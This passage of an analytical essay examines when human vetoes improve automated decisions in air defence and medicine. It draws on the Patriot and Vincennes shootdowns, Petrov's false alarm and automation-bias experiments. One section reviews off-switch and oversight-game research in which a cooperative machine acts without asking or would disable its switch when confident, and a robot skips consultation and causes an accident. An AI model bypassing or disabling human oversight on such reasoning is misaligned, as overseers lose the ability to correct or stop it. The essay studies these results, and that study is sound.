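With these numbers, the veto does harm unless the operator is at least 2.25 times as likely to stop a wrong shot as a right one. More generally, if a proportion *p* of proposals are wrong, a wrong shot costs *C* and a right one is worth *B*, the veto helps only when

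*h*/*f* > (1 − *p*)*B* / *pC*

An operator whose *h* and *f* are equal cannot tell targets apart, so the veto is hollow. But an operator who can partly tell them apart may still do harm by vetoing, if the system is usually right and a missed missile would do serious damage.

Checking also takes time. If waiting for the operator lets one real missile in 20 get through, the loss is 0.45 units per proposal, and the second operator in the table adds only about 0.65.

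The default outcome matters when the operator fails to respond. Suppose he freezes one time in ten. In automatic mode the system fires anyway, so the only loss is a tenth of the veto's value. In semi-automatic mode the system doesn't fire, so a tenth of the average value of firing, or 0.5 units, is lost as well. But if only half the proposals concerned real missiles, the average shot would do 15 units of harm, and freezing in semi-automatic mode would prevent it. The better default therefore depends on whether the average proposal is worth carrying out, and commanders who overrate the system may choose the wrong one.

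### Two errors in 41,000 sorties

In 2003, Patriot shot down two friendly aircraft in about 41,000 sorties, an error rate of roughly one per 20,500 sorties. But those shootdowns were also two of its eleven engagements, or 18%.

Both figures are correct, and Bayes' rule connects them. The rule multiplies the odds before the evidence by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times as probable the evidence is under one explanation as under the other. There were nine missiles and 41,000 friendly sorties, so before any evidence, the odds that a given object was a missile were about 1 to 4,556. Patriot engaged all nine missiles and one in 20,500 friendly sorties, so an engagement was 20,500 times as probable for a missile as for a friendly sortie. Multiplying the two gives odds of 4.5 to 1 that an engaged object was a missile, or nine engagements in eleven.

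The 18% therefore depends as much on how many missiles Iraq fired as on Patriot itself. If Iraq had fired 900 missiles and Patriot had engaged them all while making the same two errors, two engagements in 902 would have been wrong. If Iraq had fired one missile, two engagements in three would have been wrong. The number of missiles also affects how well crews must tell wrong shots from right ones for a veto to help. Suppose that missing a missile is as bad as shooting down an aircraft. In the actual war, a veto would have helped if crews were more than 4.5 times as likely to stop a wrong shot as a right one. With 900 missiles, they would have had to be more than 450 times as likely, which supports Hawley's view that a saturation attack requires the automatic mode.

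These figures count each sortie as one chance of error, although an aircraft might pass several batteries or none. If every sortie had passed all of the roughly 60 batteries that the Defense Science Board counted, there would have been about 2.5 million chances, and one error for about every 1.2 million chances. The share of wrong engagements would still be 18%.

Two errors in eleven engagements are also too few to estimate the error rate precisely. If the engagements were independent, a standard 95% confidence interval for the long-run share of wrong ones would run from about 2% to 52%. They were not quite independent, since commanders changed the launcher settings after the Tornado was lost.

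A less obvious assumption is that the eleven engagements represent what the system proposed, when they are only the shots that Patriot fired after any vetoes. Alpha Battery held fire on a second F-18, and the next day Echo Battery ignored fifteen missile tracks that were probably friendly aircraft. If those sixteen tracks count as proposals, 18 of 27 proposals, or two-thirds, were wrong. The crews would then have blocked 16 of the 18 wrong proposals and none of the nine right ones. But fifteen of the sixteen came from a single incident, in which Echo's officers had stopped believing their screen. Without that incident, the crews blocked one of three wrong proposals. Records of the tracks that crews declined to shoot at would be better evidence of the veto's worth than the number of aircraft lost.

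### Petrov's five missiles

Petrov's argument that nobody starts a nuclear war with five missiles also rests on likelihood ratios. Nobody knows the true probabilities, so the numbers below are invented to show how the argument works. They describe a million hypothetical nights as tense as that one.

| What happens | Nights per million | Chance that the screen shows only five missiles | Nights with five on the screen |
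|---|---|---|---|
| Attack by hundreds of missiles | 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1 |
| Attack by about five missiles | 1 | Certain | 1 |
| False alarm | 1,000 | 1 in 2 | 500 |

An officer who knew only that the alarm had sounded would put the chance of a real attack at 101 in 1,101, or about 9%, which is high enough to justify waking the leadership. Once he sees only five missiles on the screen, the chance falls to 1.1 in 501.1, or about 1 in 450, and the odds of an attack fall by a factor of about 46.

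Nearly all of that effect comes from the assumption that small attacks are very rare. If an attack by five missiles were as likely as an attack by hundreds, the count would leave the chance of a real attack at 17%, because it would rule out a massive attack but not a small one, and would also rule out about half the false alarms. Petrov's argument therefore depended on his belief about how a war would start.

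The model would match Petrov's own estimate of 50-50 only if small attacks happened on 500 nights per million, five times as often as massive ones.

The telescope's empty image would have halved the odds of an attack again, to about 1 in 900, if operators missed a real flame half the time and a false alarm always left the image empty. The ground radars' lack of detections had a likelihood ratio of 1, because they could not yet have detected anything.

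The model also gives an estimate of the danger of a large false alarm, like the American one of June 1980. If one false alarm in 100 showed hundreds of missiles, there would be ten nights per million with a false alarm of that size and about 100 with a real massive attack. An officer who believed every warning of hundreds of missiles would be wrong one time in eleven.

### Ten voices and one source

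As with the two Patriot radars, a second report is worth much more if it is independent of the first. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives a medical example. One person in 1,000 has a disease, and a doctor and an AI system each flag 70% of the sick and 1% of the healthy. A single flag raises the probability of disease to only 6.5%, because healthy people far outnumber the sick. Two independent flags raise it to 83.1%. If the AI system merely repeated the doctor's conclusion, its flag would leave the probability at 6.5%.

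The crew of the Vincennes heard several reports of an F-14, probably all based on one misread code. Counting the ten airline flights scheduled from Bandar Abbas that day against the one F-14 patrol gives rough starting odds of 1 to 10 that the aircraft was an F-14. If the crew would read a military code ten times as often from an F-14 as from an airliner, the first reading brings the odds to even.

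Next, the crew saw "F-14" typed on the large screen, and several of them believed that the signals-intelligence team had also reported an F-14. The assistant would have typed the same label after the announcement whether the aircraft was a fighter or an airliner, so the label's likelihood ratio was 1. If the signals team had reported nothing of its own, the correct probability was still 50%. Anyone who treated the label and the supposed report as two more independent readings would have multiplied the odds by ten for each and reached 100 to 1, or 99% certainty.

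The second IFF query, which returned no military code, was new evidence. If an F-14 would have repeated its code nine times out of ten, a reply without one was about ten times as likely from an airliner as from an F-14. That would have returned the odds to their starting value of 1 to 10, so this one query should have outweighed all the repetition.

Psychologists and economists call it correlation neglect when people treat reports as independent even though they share a source. Amin and colleagues measure the overlap between two sources with a coefficient, the proportion of one source's information that is also in the other. Hearing a second source never makes people do worse on average if they allow for the overlap, but it can if they ignore it, because they may lose more by counting the shared information twice than they gain from the new information. In their model, this happens when the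 overlap is substantial and the second source is fairly weak. When a label is repeated in a noisy control room, the overlap is close to 1, so the repetition can do little except increase misplaced confidence.

### Measuring the human share of a decision

The calculations so far ask whether a veto improves decisions. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, ask how much of a decision comes from the person at all. Their measure uses entropy, which is the amount of uncertainty about an outcome, in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit and a certain outcome has none. For an event with probability *q*, the formula is

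H = −*q* log₂ *q* − (1 − *q*) log₂(1 − *q*)

Let *Y* be the system's classification of a track and *Z* the final action, to engage or not. The human share of responsibility is

Resp(*Z*) = H(*Z*|*Y*) / H(*Z*)

The denominator is the uncertainty about the action for an observer who knows nothing about the case. The numerator is the uncertainty that remains once the observer knows what the system recommended. The operator's share is zero if he always follows the system, because no uncertainty remains, and 1 if his decisions are unrelated to the system's output, because all of it remains.

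Suppose a system labels half of all tracks as targets, and its operator follows the label nine times in ten, whichever label it gives. He engages half the tracks overall, so H(*Z*) is 1 bit. Once the label is known, 0.47 bits of uncertainty about his action remain, which is the entropy of an event with probability 0.1. His share is therefore 47%, which is surprisingly high given that he overrules the system only one time in ten. If he overruled it one time in 100, his share would be 8%.

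The measure does not depend on whether the operator overrules the system correctly. Suppose the system is wrong about a tenth of tracks of each kind. An operator who overrules exactly those tracks is always right. One who overrules a random tenth is right only 82% of the time, compared with 90% for the system alone. Both have a share of 47%. An operator who ignored the system and tossed a coin would have a share of 100%. A high share therefore shows that the operator influences the outcome, which an effective veto requires, but not that he improves it.

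A low share can also be reasonable. Douer and Meyer model an autonomous weapon and an operator who each observe a different property of the target, and assume the operator combines the two perfectly. They rate each by its sensitivity, a standard measure of how well it can tell targets from things that resemble them. When the system's sensitivity is more than double the operator's, the operator's share drops below 20%. At more than triple, it is close to zero. A rational operator defers to a much better system, so the low share in such a case comes from good judgment rather than laziness. If the operator and the designers weigh mistakes differently, the operator's share rises, because he has reason to overrule recommendations based on the designers' priorities.

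The same model gives equal shares to an operator who must approve each shot and one who can only stop it. Douer and Meyer conclude that the difference between being in the loop and on the loop is sometimes smaller than people think. That follows only for an operator who always responds in time, because their model leaves out time and cannot represent an operator who freezes.

The measure is also an average over many decisions, so nobody can calculate it for a single shootdown. It could be useful in training exercises, where an army can record hundreds of recommendations and responses. An army that also recorded whether each target was real could compute *h* and *f* and find out whether its operators' influence improved its decisions.

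### A machine that gains from its off switch

The veto formula also appears in research on whether an AI system would let people switch it off. A system that pursues a fixed goal has a reason to prevent this, because it cannot achieve the goal once it is off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, computer scientists at the University of California, Berkeley, asked whether a machine that was unsure what people wanted would behave differently.

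In their off-switch game, a robot considers an action whose value to a human, *U*, it does not know. It has three choices. It can act at once and disable the switch, which yields *U*. It can switch itself off, which yields zero. Or it can propose the action and wait, in which case the human either lets it go ahead, for *U*, or switches it off, for zero. The robot has no interests of its own and tries only to maximise the human's payoff. If π(*U*) is the probability that the human allows an action worth *U*, the robot's gain from waiting is

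Δ = E[π(*U*)*U*] − max(E[*U*], 0)

A rational human allows the action exactly when *U* is not negative. The first term then becomes E[max(*U*, 0)], and Δ is the value of a perfectly informed veto. Δ is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot assigns some probability to both a good and a bad outcome. The robot therefore leaves the switch working, because the human's decision provides information about *U* that the robot lacks.

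*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) works through an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, one of the game's inventors. An assistant called Rob is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking could be worth anything from −40 to 60 to her, with every value equally likely, so booking at once is worth 10 on average. If Rob asks first, Alice will agree 60% of the time, and in those cases the hotel is worth 30 to her on average, so asking is worth 18. If Rob is more confident and thinks the range is −10 to 90, booking at once is worth 40 and asking is worth 40.5. Rob should still ask, but gains only half a unit by it.

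Neth points out that this small gain can disappear if Rob might mishear Alice, taking a "no" for a "yes" or the reverse. If each error has probability *e*, asking is worth 40.5 − 41*e* to the confident Rob, so a 1.3% chance of mishearing makes booking at once the better choice. The less confident Rob gets 18 − 26*e* from asking and should keep asking until that chance reaches 31%. A confident machine will therefore stop consulting people at much smaller doubts about their reliability than a less confident one.

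Hadfield-Menell and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about human error. They assume that the robot's belief about *U* follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², and find that

Δ = σ² E[π′(*U*)] − |μ| Pr(*C*)

Here π′ is how quickly the human's probability of approving rises as the action gets better, and Pr(*C*) is the probability that she overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is the benefit of consulting someone who can tell good actions from bad. The second is the expected loss from her corrections if she made them at random. Waiting for her decision is worthwhile only if the first term is larger, so the robot should defer more when it is uncertain and less when the human is unreliable. "The Off-Switch Game" gives the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which should not offer the child a big red off switch.

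The condition for deferring resembles the one for a Patriot operator, whose *h* had to exceed his *f* by enough. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) drops the original paper's assumption that human error follows a particular pattern. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), the human sends a message from which the machine estimates her preferences. It finds that if she makes errors, the machine will leave its switch working only if it remains uncertain about what she wants.

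### When person and machine see different things

In the original game, the human knows everything relevant about the action. Air-defence crews did not, and neither will most people who supervise an advanced AI system. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) models a human and a machine that each see only part of the situation, but still share the same goal and reason perfectly.

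One of the paper's examples is about deleting files. The human observes whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and the machine observes whether the code it has obtained is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code has a payoff of zero.

| Human sees | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

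If the machine always asks, the human learns nothing about the code from its request. On version 1.0, she expects a payoff of (3 − 5)/2 = −1 from running it, so she refuses. On version 2.0, she expects (−1 + 5)/2 = 2, so she agrees. The average payoff is 1.

The machine can do better by running legacy code without asking and consulting the human only about modern code. Legacy code is worth (3 − 1)/2 = 1 on average. When the machine asks, the human can infer that the code is modern, so she refuses version 1.0, which yields 0, and allows version 2.0, which yields 5, for an average of 2.5. The overall average is 1.75, and Garber and colleagues show that no other strategy does as well. If the machine never asked, it would run only the legacy code and average 0.5, so consulting the human occasionally adds more than consulting her every time.

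In this example, a perfectly cooperative machine bypasses a perfectly rational human half the time, and both are better off than if it always deferred. In a variant, giving the human more detail about her operating system leads the machine to ask less often, while the payoff rises from 1 to 4/3. How often a machine consults people is therefore a poor measure of how well they control it. But these results assume that the payoff captures everything the human cares about. Garber and colleagues warn that it may not, in which case a machine that bypasses her to raise the payoff could be doing something she would object to.

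They also prove that whenever one party's observations add nothing to the other's, the better-informed party can make every decision alone without loss. This formalizes the case of a veto holder who learns nothing beyond the proposal. The crew that shot down the Tornado came close to that position, because the computer had already taken the missing IFF reply into account.

The theorem does not show that the Patriot computer should have decided alone. It assumes that the better-informed party uses its information perfectly, but Patriot's criteria for identifying an anti-radiation missile were far too broad. A crew who knew about that fault could have used the same data better than the computer did. Knowledge of how a system fails is information the system lacks, even when its operator has the same radar data.

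*The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025), a more recent paper, lets the human decide whether to pay attention. At each step, the machine chooses whether to act or ask, while the human simultaneously chooses whether to trust or oversee it. She can intervene only if it asks and she has chosen to oversee. The game is meant for what they call passive loss of control, in which, for example, people come to trust a system more than it deserves. In tests on office-style tasks with hidden risks, two language models trained in the two roles learned to coordinate and committed fewer safety violations. Because a language model played the human, the tests show that language models can learn the arrangement, but not that tired or overconfident people would.

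In *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, Tong (2026) shows how an operator's misplaced trust can lead to an accident even when the machine is cooperative. A warehouse robot proposes to grab an item quickly from a high shelf. If the shelf is sound, the human operator gains 430 from the grab. If a bracket is giving way, she loses 840. The robot's sensors can detect the damage, but the operator knows only that there is a 30% chance of it. She expects 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49 from the grab, so she would allow it even if the robot asked. Asking reduces the payoff, and the robot can predict that it wouldn't change her decision, so it makes the grab without asking even when the bracket is giving way, and the stack falls.

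The operator would intervene unprompted only if she thought the chance of damage was above 430/1,270, or 34%. But if she knew that the robot asked only when it had found a problem, she would infer from the request that the bracket was failing and stop the grab at once. Tong concludes that designers should make such requests credible, for instance by keeping them rare.

If a semi-automatic weapon requires approval before every shot, the request itself gives the crew no information. A different prompt for tracks that only just met the criteria for a missile would show the crew when to slow down. To provide one, Patriot's computer would have needed a reasonably accurate measure of the uncertainty in its classifications. The prompt would not have helped with the track that led to the F-18's loss if, as Riggs's sources said, that track looked highly credible.

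### How well the games fit the three cases

| Assumption | Vincennes | Patriot | Petrov |
|---|---|---|---|
| The machine chooses whether to consult a person | No: Aegis needed Rogers's order | No: people set the mode | No: several launches set off an automatic signal |
| The person has evidence the machine lacks | Some, such as the flight timetable | Very little | Some, such as knowledge of the satellites' faults |
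| Consulting the person costs nothing | No: the aircraft was closing | No: a real missile would have kept coming | Nearly, if Soviet leaders would have waited for other evidence |
| The person reasons correctly from the evidence | No | Doubtful: crews had learned not to question the symbol | Mostly |

Aegis, Patriot and the Soviet satellite system followed rules that people had written. They had no model of their operators and did not choose whether to defer to them. The games therefore cannot explain what these systems did, and a solution that makes the machine uncertain about human aims could not have been applied to them.

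The uncertainty was also of a different kind. Rob does not know what Alice wants, whereas everybody in the three cases agreed that shooting down an airliner or a friendly jet would be terrible. They disagreed, or were mistaken, about what the object was. The veto formula still applies, because it requires only that the payoff be unknown. But while Alice can answer a question about hotels because people usually know their own preferences, an operator asked about a radar track needs some way to find out what it is.

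The games fit better if the commanders take the robot's role. Before the fighting started, they could let Patriot fire by itself, make it wait for approval, or keep its launchers on standby. These are close to the robot's three choices, and the gain from waiting depends in the same way on how sure the commanders are that the system is right. If they believe it never mistakes an aircraft for a missile, a crew's veto has no value to them and automatic mode looks like the obvious choice. The Army had test results that contradicted this belief. By the logic of the off-switch game, its commanders should have been less certain about the computer, and so should have given crews enough information for their decisions to be useful.

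All these games also assume that the person who can intervene has the same payoffs as the people affected, but an operator in combat may not. In the opening example, where a missed missile counts as a loss of 10 units and a downed friendly aircraft as a loss of 40, he should stop the shot whenever he thinks there is more than a 10/(10 + 40) = 20% chance that the target is friendly. But the missile may be heading for him and his crew. If he therefore counts a missed missile as a loss of 160 units, he will stop the shot only when he is more than 80% sure that the target is friendly. Captains who remembered the Stark had good reason to think that way, and better evidence would have changed their decisions only if it was strong enough to meet the higher threshold.

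## Experiments on deference to automated advice

Hawley, writing about Patriot, and Singer, writing about the Vincennes, both assume that people tend to accept what a computer tells them and stop checking it. Accidents are a poor test of this because investigators mostly study crews after something has gone wrong. Experimenters can instead give many people the same wrong advice and count how many follow it.

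Researchers distinguish two kinds of mistake. People make an error of commission when they follow wrong advice, as the Patriot crew did when it fired at the Tornado, and an error of omission when they miss something because the system did not flag it. Complacency, or checking a system too little because it usually works, can lead to both. The opposite fault is under-trust, or rejecting good advice, which psychologists often call algorithm aversion.

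### Students in a simulated cockpit

The psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published one of the best-known experiments in 1999 as *Does automation bias decision-making?* Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, describes the experiment in detail, along with several follow-ups.

In a simple flight simulator, eighty students kept a symbol on a moving target while watching four gauges and a map. Half also had an automated aid that announced events and told them which button to press. The experimenters warned them the aid could fail, but said the gauges and map were always right. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on six others.

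Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it, so the omissions came from having the aid rather than from general carelessness. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, and 23% followed all six.

The students with the aid did better overall, with about 89 correct responses compared with 84 for those without it, because the aid was usually right. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) still presented the results as a warning about modern cockpits.

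On average, these students estimated that the aid announced 81% of events, when it actually announced 94%. They relied on it too much even though they underrated it, so their problem was more where they looked than what they believed about the aid. Students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for monitoring made more errors of both kinds.

Skitka then asked whether people notice the contrary evidence and dismiss it, or never look for it. Seventy students imagined flying an airliner whose computer reported a fire in one engine while the gauges showed that the other was failing. Skitka told them how reliable each source was and asked which engine they would shut down. With both sources in front of them, the students showed no overall preference for the computer and mostly followed the more reliable source. Skitka concluded that the students in the earlier simulator experiment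 had probably failed to check their gauges.

In two more scenarios, about a car and a nuclear power plant, one source indicated that action was needed and another indicated that it wasn't. People tended to act, whether the indication to act came from the computer or the gauges. In the nuclear plant scenario, this tendency was stronger when ignoring a real fault could release radioactivity. Some of what looks like deference to a missile warning may therefore be a preference for acting against a danger. The comparison is imperfect, though, because shutting down a reactor is the cautious choice and firing a missile may not be.

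The engineer Mary Cummings applied this research to military decision aids in *Automation Bias in Intelligent Time Critical Decision Support Systems* (2004). She argued that people tend not to look for contrary information once a computer has offered a solution, and that time pressure can make this worse.

### Friend or enemy in ten seconds

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) ran a much larger experiment on a task closer to air defence. About 9,000 adults in nine countries had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft belonged to their own country or to an enemy. They usually then received a suggestion attributed to an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The experimenters randomised whether the suggestion was right and whether they described its source as extensively tested and trained or as still in testing.

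People with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answers after AI advice about 20% of the time, compared with 25% for people with a moderate amount and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn argue that complete beginners distrust AI, people who know a little trust it too much, and people who know a lot judge it better.

The curve is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because a person who changes an answer may be correcting a mistake. Like Douer and Meyer's measure of responsibility, it shows how much influence one party has, not whether that influence helps. In a more relevant analysis of people who had done badly during practice, the share of changes that were improvements rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as their background in AI increased. The top of the scale also has few people, since only 25 answered both questions about AI correctly.

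People changed their answers most often when the advice came from a human analyst described as well trained. This fits the Vincennes case, where the officers around Rogers relied mostly on each other. A crew that learned to doubt only machines could still trust each other too much.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the U.S. Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds, where people could check the advice against the picture, the cadets had an 8% chance of following wrong AI advice, compared with 18% for the civilians, after adjustment for other differences.

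Military training therefore does not have to produce automation bias. But the study cannot show that training caused the difference, because West Point selects its students, and the cadets took the test in 2025 and the civilians in 2022. The cadets also identified 77% of the practice aircraft correctly, compared with 52% for the civilians, although the analysis adjusted for this.

The paper also reports algorithm aversion in about 45% of responses from both groups. That figure appears to include people whose first answer already matched the correct advice, so it is a poor measure of under-trust. Kahn and colleagues give the Vincennes as an example of aversion, saying that the crew rejected Aegis's correct identification of the airliner. But Aegis had not identified the aircraft as an airliner, so the crew had no such advice to reject.

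### Doctors and wrong advice

Many of the recent experiments on professionals come from medicine, and their results differ on how often experts follow wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, summarises one of the most worrying, by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms using suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

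| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, another review, describes a study of 223 health professionals who were much less accurate with wrong advice than with no advice.

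Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) reported a much more reassuring result in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*. They put 38 intensive-care doctors in a simulated ward with a mannequin for a patient, a working monitor and a researcher playing the nurse. The doctors chose drug doses for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and then saw an AI recommendation. They said they would stop 83% of the dangerous recommendations, and would either stop or ask for a senior opinion on 92%. They would also have stopped 29% of the safe ones.

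These doctors were about 2.9 times as likely to stop a dangerous recommendation as a safe one. That ratio exceeds the 2.25 required in the earlier example of a Patriot operator's veto, but not the 4.5 required in the example based on the 2003 war.

The intensive-care doctors had several advantages over the radiologists. The dangerous doses were extreme, and the doctors had already examined the patient and written down their own dose. They also had no deadline. A Patriot crew facing a misclassified fighter was probably closer to the radiologists' position, because the wrong answer looked plausible.

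Expertise and motivation may explain some of the disagreement. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. The four that found none all used experts on tasks that matched their work. Five of the other nine used paid online workers, who had little reason to check the advice carefully. The mammogram study is an exception, since its participants were radiologists reading mammograms.

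*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) tested the effect of time pressure in a pathology experiment. Participants in a hurry did not follow wrong advice more often, but they gave it more weight, and the resulting errors seemed more severe. This partly supports Cummings. A missile crew must either fire or not, rather than move an estimate part of the way towards bad advice as a pathologist can, so a little more reliance on the system could reverse the crew's decision.

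### Which remedies improve decisions

Telling people how much confidence to have in a system helps only if they are told to have less when the system is more likely to be wrong. Cadets at West Point changed their answers 8.5% of the time when the source was described as well tested and 4.6% when it was described as still in testing. They responded sensibly to the descriptions, but the experimenters had assigned these at random, so the descriptions could change only how often the cadets agreed with the source. Skitka's engine scenario is more encouraging, because students who knew the reliability of two conflicting sources usually chose the better one. However, those students had the reliability figures in front of them and were not also flying an aircraft.

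Explaining an AI's advice does not always help people resist bad recommendations. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect. In the intensive-care simulation, eye-tracking showed that doctors looked more at the AI screen when its recommendation was dangerous, but not more at the explanations.

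Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested citations to medical sources. Forty-six doctors answered dermatology questions, saw an AI system's answer with its citations, and could then revise their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. How often they changed their minds depended heavily on whether they thought a citation supported the AI's answer:

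| Doctor's view of the citations | Adopted the AI's right answer after a wrong one of their own | Gave up their own right answer when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| At least one supported the AI | 77% | 65% |
| None supported the AI | 34% | 8% |

When a citation seemed supportive, the doctors gave way to wrong advice nearly as often as to right advice, so their veto was of little use. Relying on the citations was still reasonable on average, because the AI was right 93% of the time when most of the doctors rating a question saw support for its answer, and 66% of the time when they did not. The figures for wrong advice come from only 48 decisions. The doctors also judged the citations themselves, so the citations may not have caused the whole difference. In the F-18 case, the second battery's report probably had an effect similar to that of a supportive citation.

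Asking people to judge before they see automated advice seems like a safeguard against deference, but it did not raise doctors' overall scores in one randomized trial. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 70 doctors to see an AI opinion either before or after forming their own. Doctors who saw it first scored 85% and those who saw it second 82%, a difference that could easily be chance. Both groups did better than doctors using conventional resources, who scored 75%. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the doctors who saw the AI's opinion first did significantly better, by about nine percentage points.

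Judging first therefore did not improve decisions in this trial. But the AI was usually right, which favoured doctors who agreed with it, so the trial is a weak test of whether judging first protects against bad advice. Judging first also had an unexpected drawback: when the AI had the doctor's answers, they seemed to influence its analysis, which was supposed to be independent. This made agreement between the doctor and the AI weaker evidence that they were right.

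Skitka tested training and reminders on 144 students, using the same simulator. Ordering them to verify every instruction made no significant difference, and neither did adding the word "Verify" to each one. A reminder that appears every time does not show which instruction is wrong. Teaching students about errors of omission and commission reduced the average number of wrong instructions they followed from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six, but did not reduce omissions.

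General training in AI may not be enough to stop people from deferring to wrong automated advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* compared trained doctors who received some wrong advice with others who received only correct advice. According to Patel's newsletter on the trial, the doctors who received only correct advice scored 84.9%, and those who received some wrong advice scored about 14 percentage points lower. Patel concludes that training does not overcome the bias, but all the doctors had been trained, so the trial cannot show how much worse they would have done without training.

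Training crews on a system that is made to fail is a more specific remedy, though the evidence for it is indirect. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues quote, found that people make more automation-bias errors with an aid that is always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. Planned failures might therefore keep a crew checking the system's output, but they could also teach the crew to ignore the system, as Echo Battery's officers did after the F-18 was lost. An exercise would need to mix real threats with false ones and score crews on both.

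In Skitka's experiment, 48 pairs of students made about as many errors of each kind as 48 students working alone. The second student in each pair watched the same display while doing multiplication problems, and so had no new evidence and less attention to spare.

The intensive-care doctors asked for a senior opinion in 40% of cases before seeing any recommendation and in 57% after seeing a dangerous one. This would help if the senior doctor rejected the recommendation, which the researchers assumed but did not test. A second person can also make things worse. Two junior doctors changed their minds and accepted a dangerous recommendation when the nurse argued for it.

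In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that making professional pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect on it. Pilots who already felt accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable. These results give little support to the Army board's hope that reprimanding the tactical director in the F-18 case would improve later decisions.

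### From the laboratory to the battery

Wrong advice is much more common in experiments than in most real work. Skitka's aid failed on 12 events in 100, and the radiologists received 12 wrong suggestions in 40. A Patriot operator could serve for years without seeing the system mistake a friendly aircraft for a missile. If people check less when a system always seems right, experiments probably understate how complacent such an operator would become.

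The experiments also leave out most of an operator's fatigue. The students in Skitka's first experiment flew for about 67 minutes in total, and the doctors in the trial that had them judge first worked for an hour. A Patriot operator may have to decide after almost a full day of boredom.

Nobody in these experiments expected to die if he wrongly rejected a warning, and that fear could make people either more or less likely to follow automated advice. Skitka's nuclear scenario suggests that danger makes people more willing to act, which for a missile crew means firing. But danger also gives people a reason to look carefully, which many online volunteers lack.

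The experiments also leave out rank. The nurse in the intensive-care simulation had no authority to order a doctor to accept the AI's recommendation. Echo Battery fired after an order from its command post, so to hold fire its soldiers would have had to doubt their superiors as well as their screen. An experiment on one person and a computer cannot measure how hard it is to doubt both.

Most of the cadets and intensive-care doctors resisted bad advice, and these contrary results weaken the broadest explanation of the Patriot shootdowns, that anyone who sits at an automated console will come to defer to it. They fit Hawley's narrower explanation, that Patriot crews deferred because the Army had taught them to trust the system and had not taught them where it went wrong. The doctors already knew what a reasonable dose looked like when they saw the AI's, while Patriot crews did not know what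 a misclassified fighter would look like.

Even this narrower explanation does not fit the two shootdowns equally well. In Skitka's simulator, whenever an automated instruction was wrong, a reliable gauge or map contradicted it. The crew that fired at the Tornado had almost no such evidence. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer more when advice is harder to check, but even a careful crew might have fired without other evidence.

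In the F-18 case, the failure to check the track's speed before the launch resembles what Skitka found. But if Hawley is right, the director was mistaken about what his own order would do, and none of these experiments tested that kind of mistake.

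## Whether rules on human control would catch these failures

The Army's standard for Patriot was "positive human control". Hawley complained that nobody had ever defined the phrase clearly, and that "a warm body" at the console was enough to meet it. Both batteries that shot down friendly aircraft had soldiers at their consoles, so both met the standard on that reading.

Governments have written more careful rules since the three incidents, but one can still ask whether the Vincennes, the Patriot batteries and Petrov's station at Serpukhov-15 would have broken them.

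### Directive 3000.09

The main American rule is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon first issued in 2012. The current version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires weapon designers to make sure that commanders and operators can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" to any use of force.

The directive does not define "appropriate". Just Security cites a 2016 statement in which American diplomats said the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level of judgment depends on where the weapon operates. The directive also does not require a person to approve each shot. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) quotes an analyst at the Congressional Research Service who reads the clause as covering broader decisions about how, when, where and why to use a weapon. A person could study the area, decide to deploy the weapon and then leave it to work alone.

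The Vincennes and the Patriot batteries would easily have met this standard. Captain Rogers turned the firing key himself, and officers chose where to place the Patriot batteries and which mode to run them in. Serpukhov-15 would have fallen outside the directive even if it had been American, because it produced warnings and controlled no weapons.

The directive's other requirements are stricter. Realistic tests must show that a weapon works as expected and seldom fails. Training must cover the system's limits as well as its abilities. Controls and displays must make sense to a trained operator, show what the system is doing and come with clear procedures for switching functions on and off. A weapon that cannot complete an engagement as its commander intends must stop or prompt for further input.

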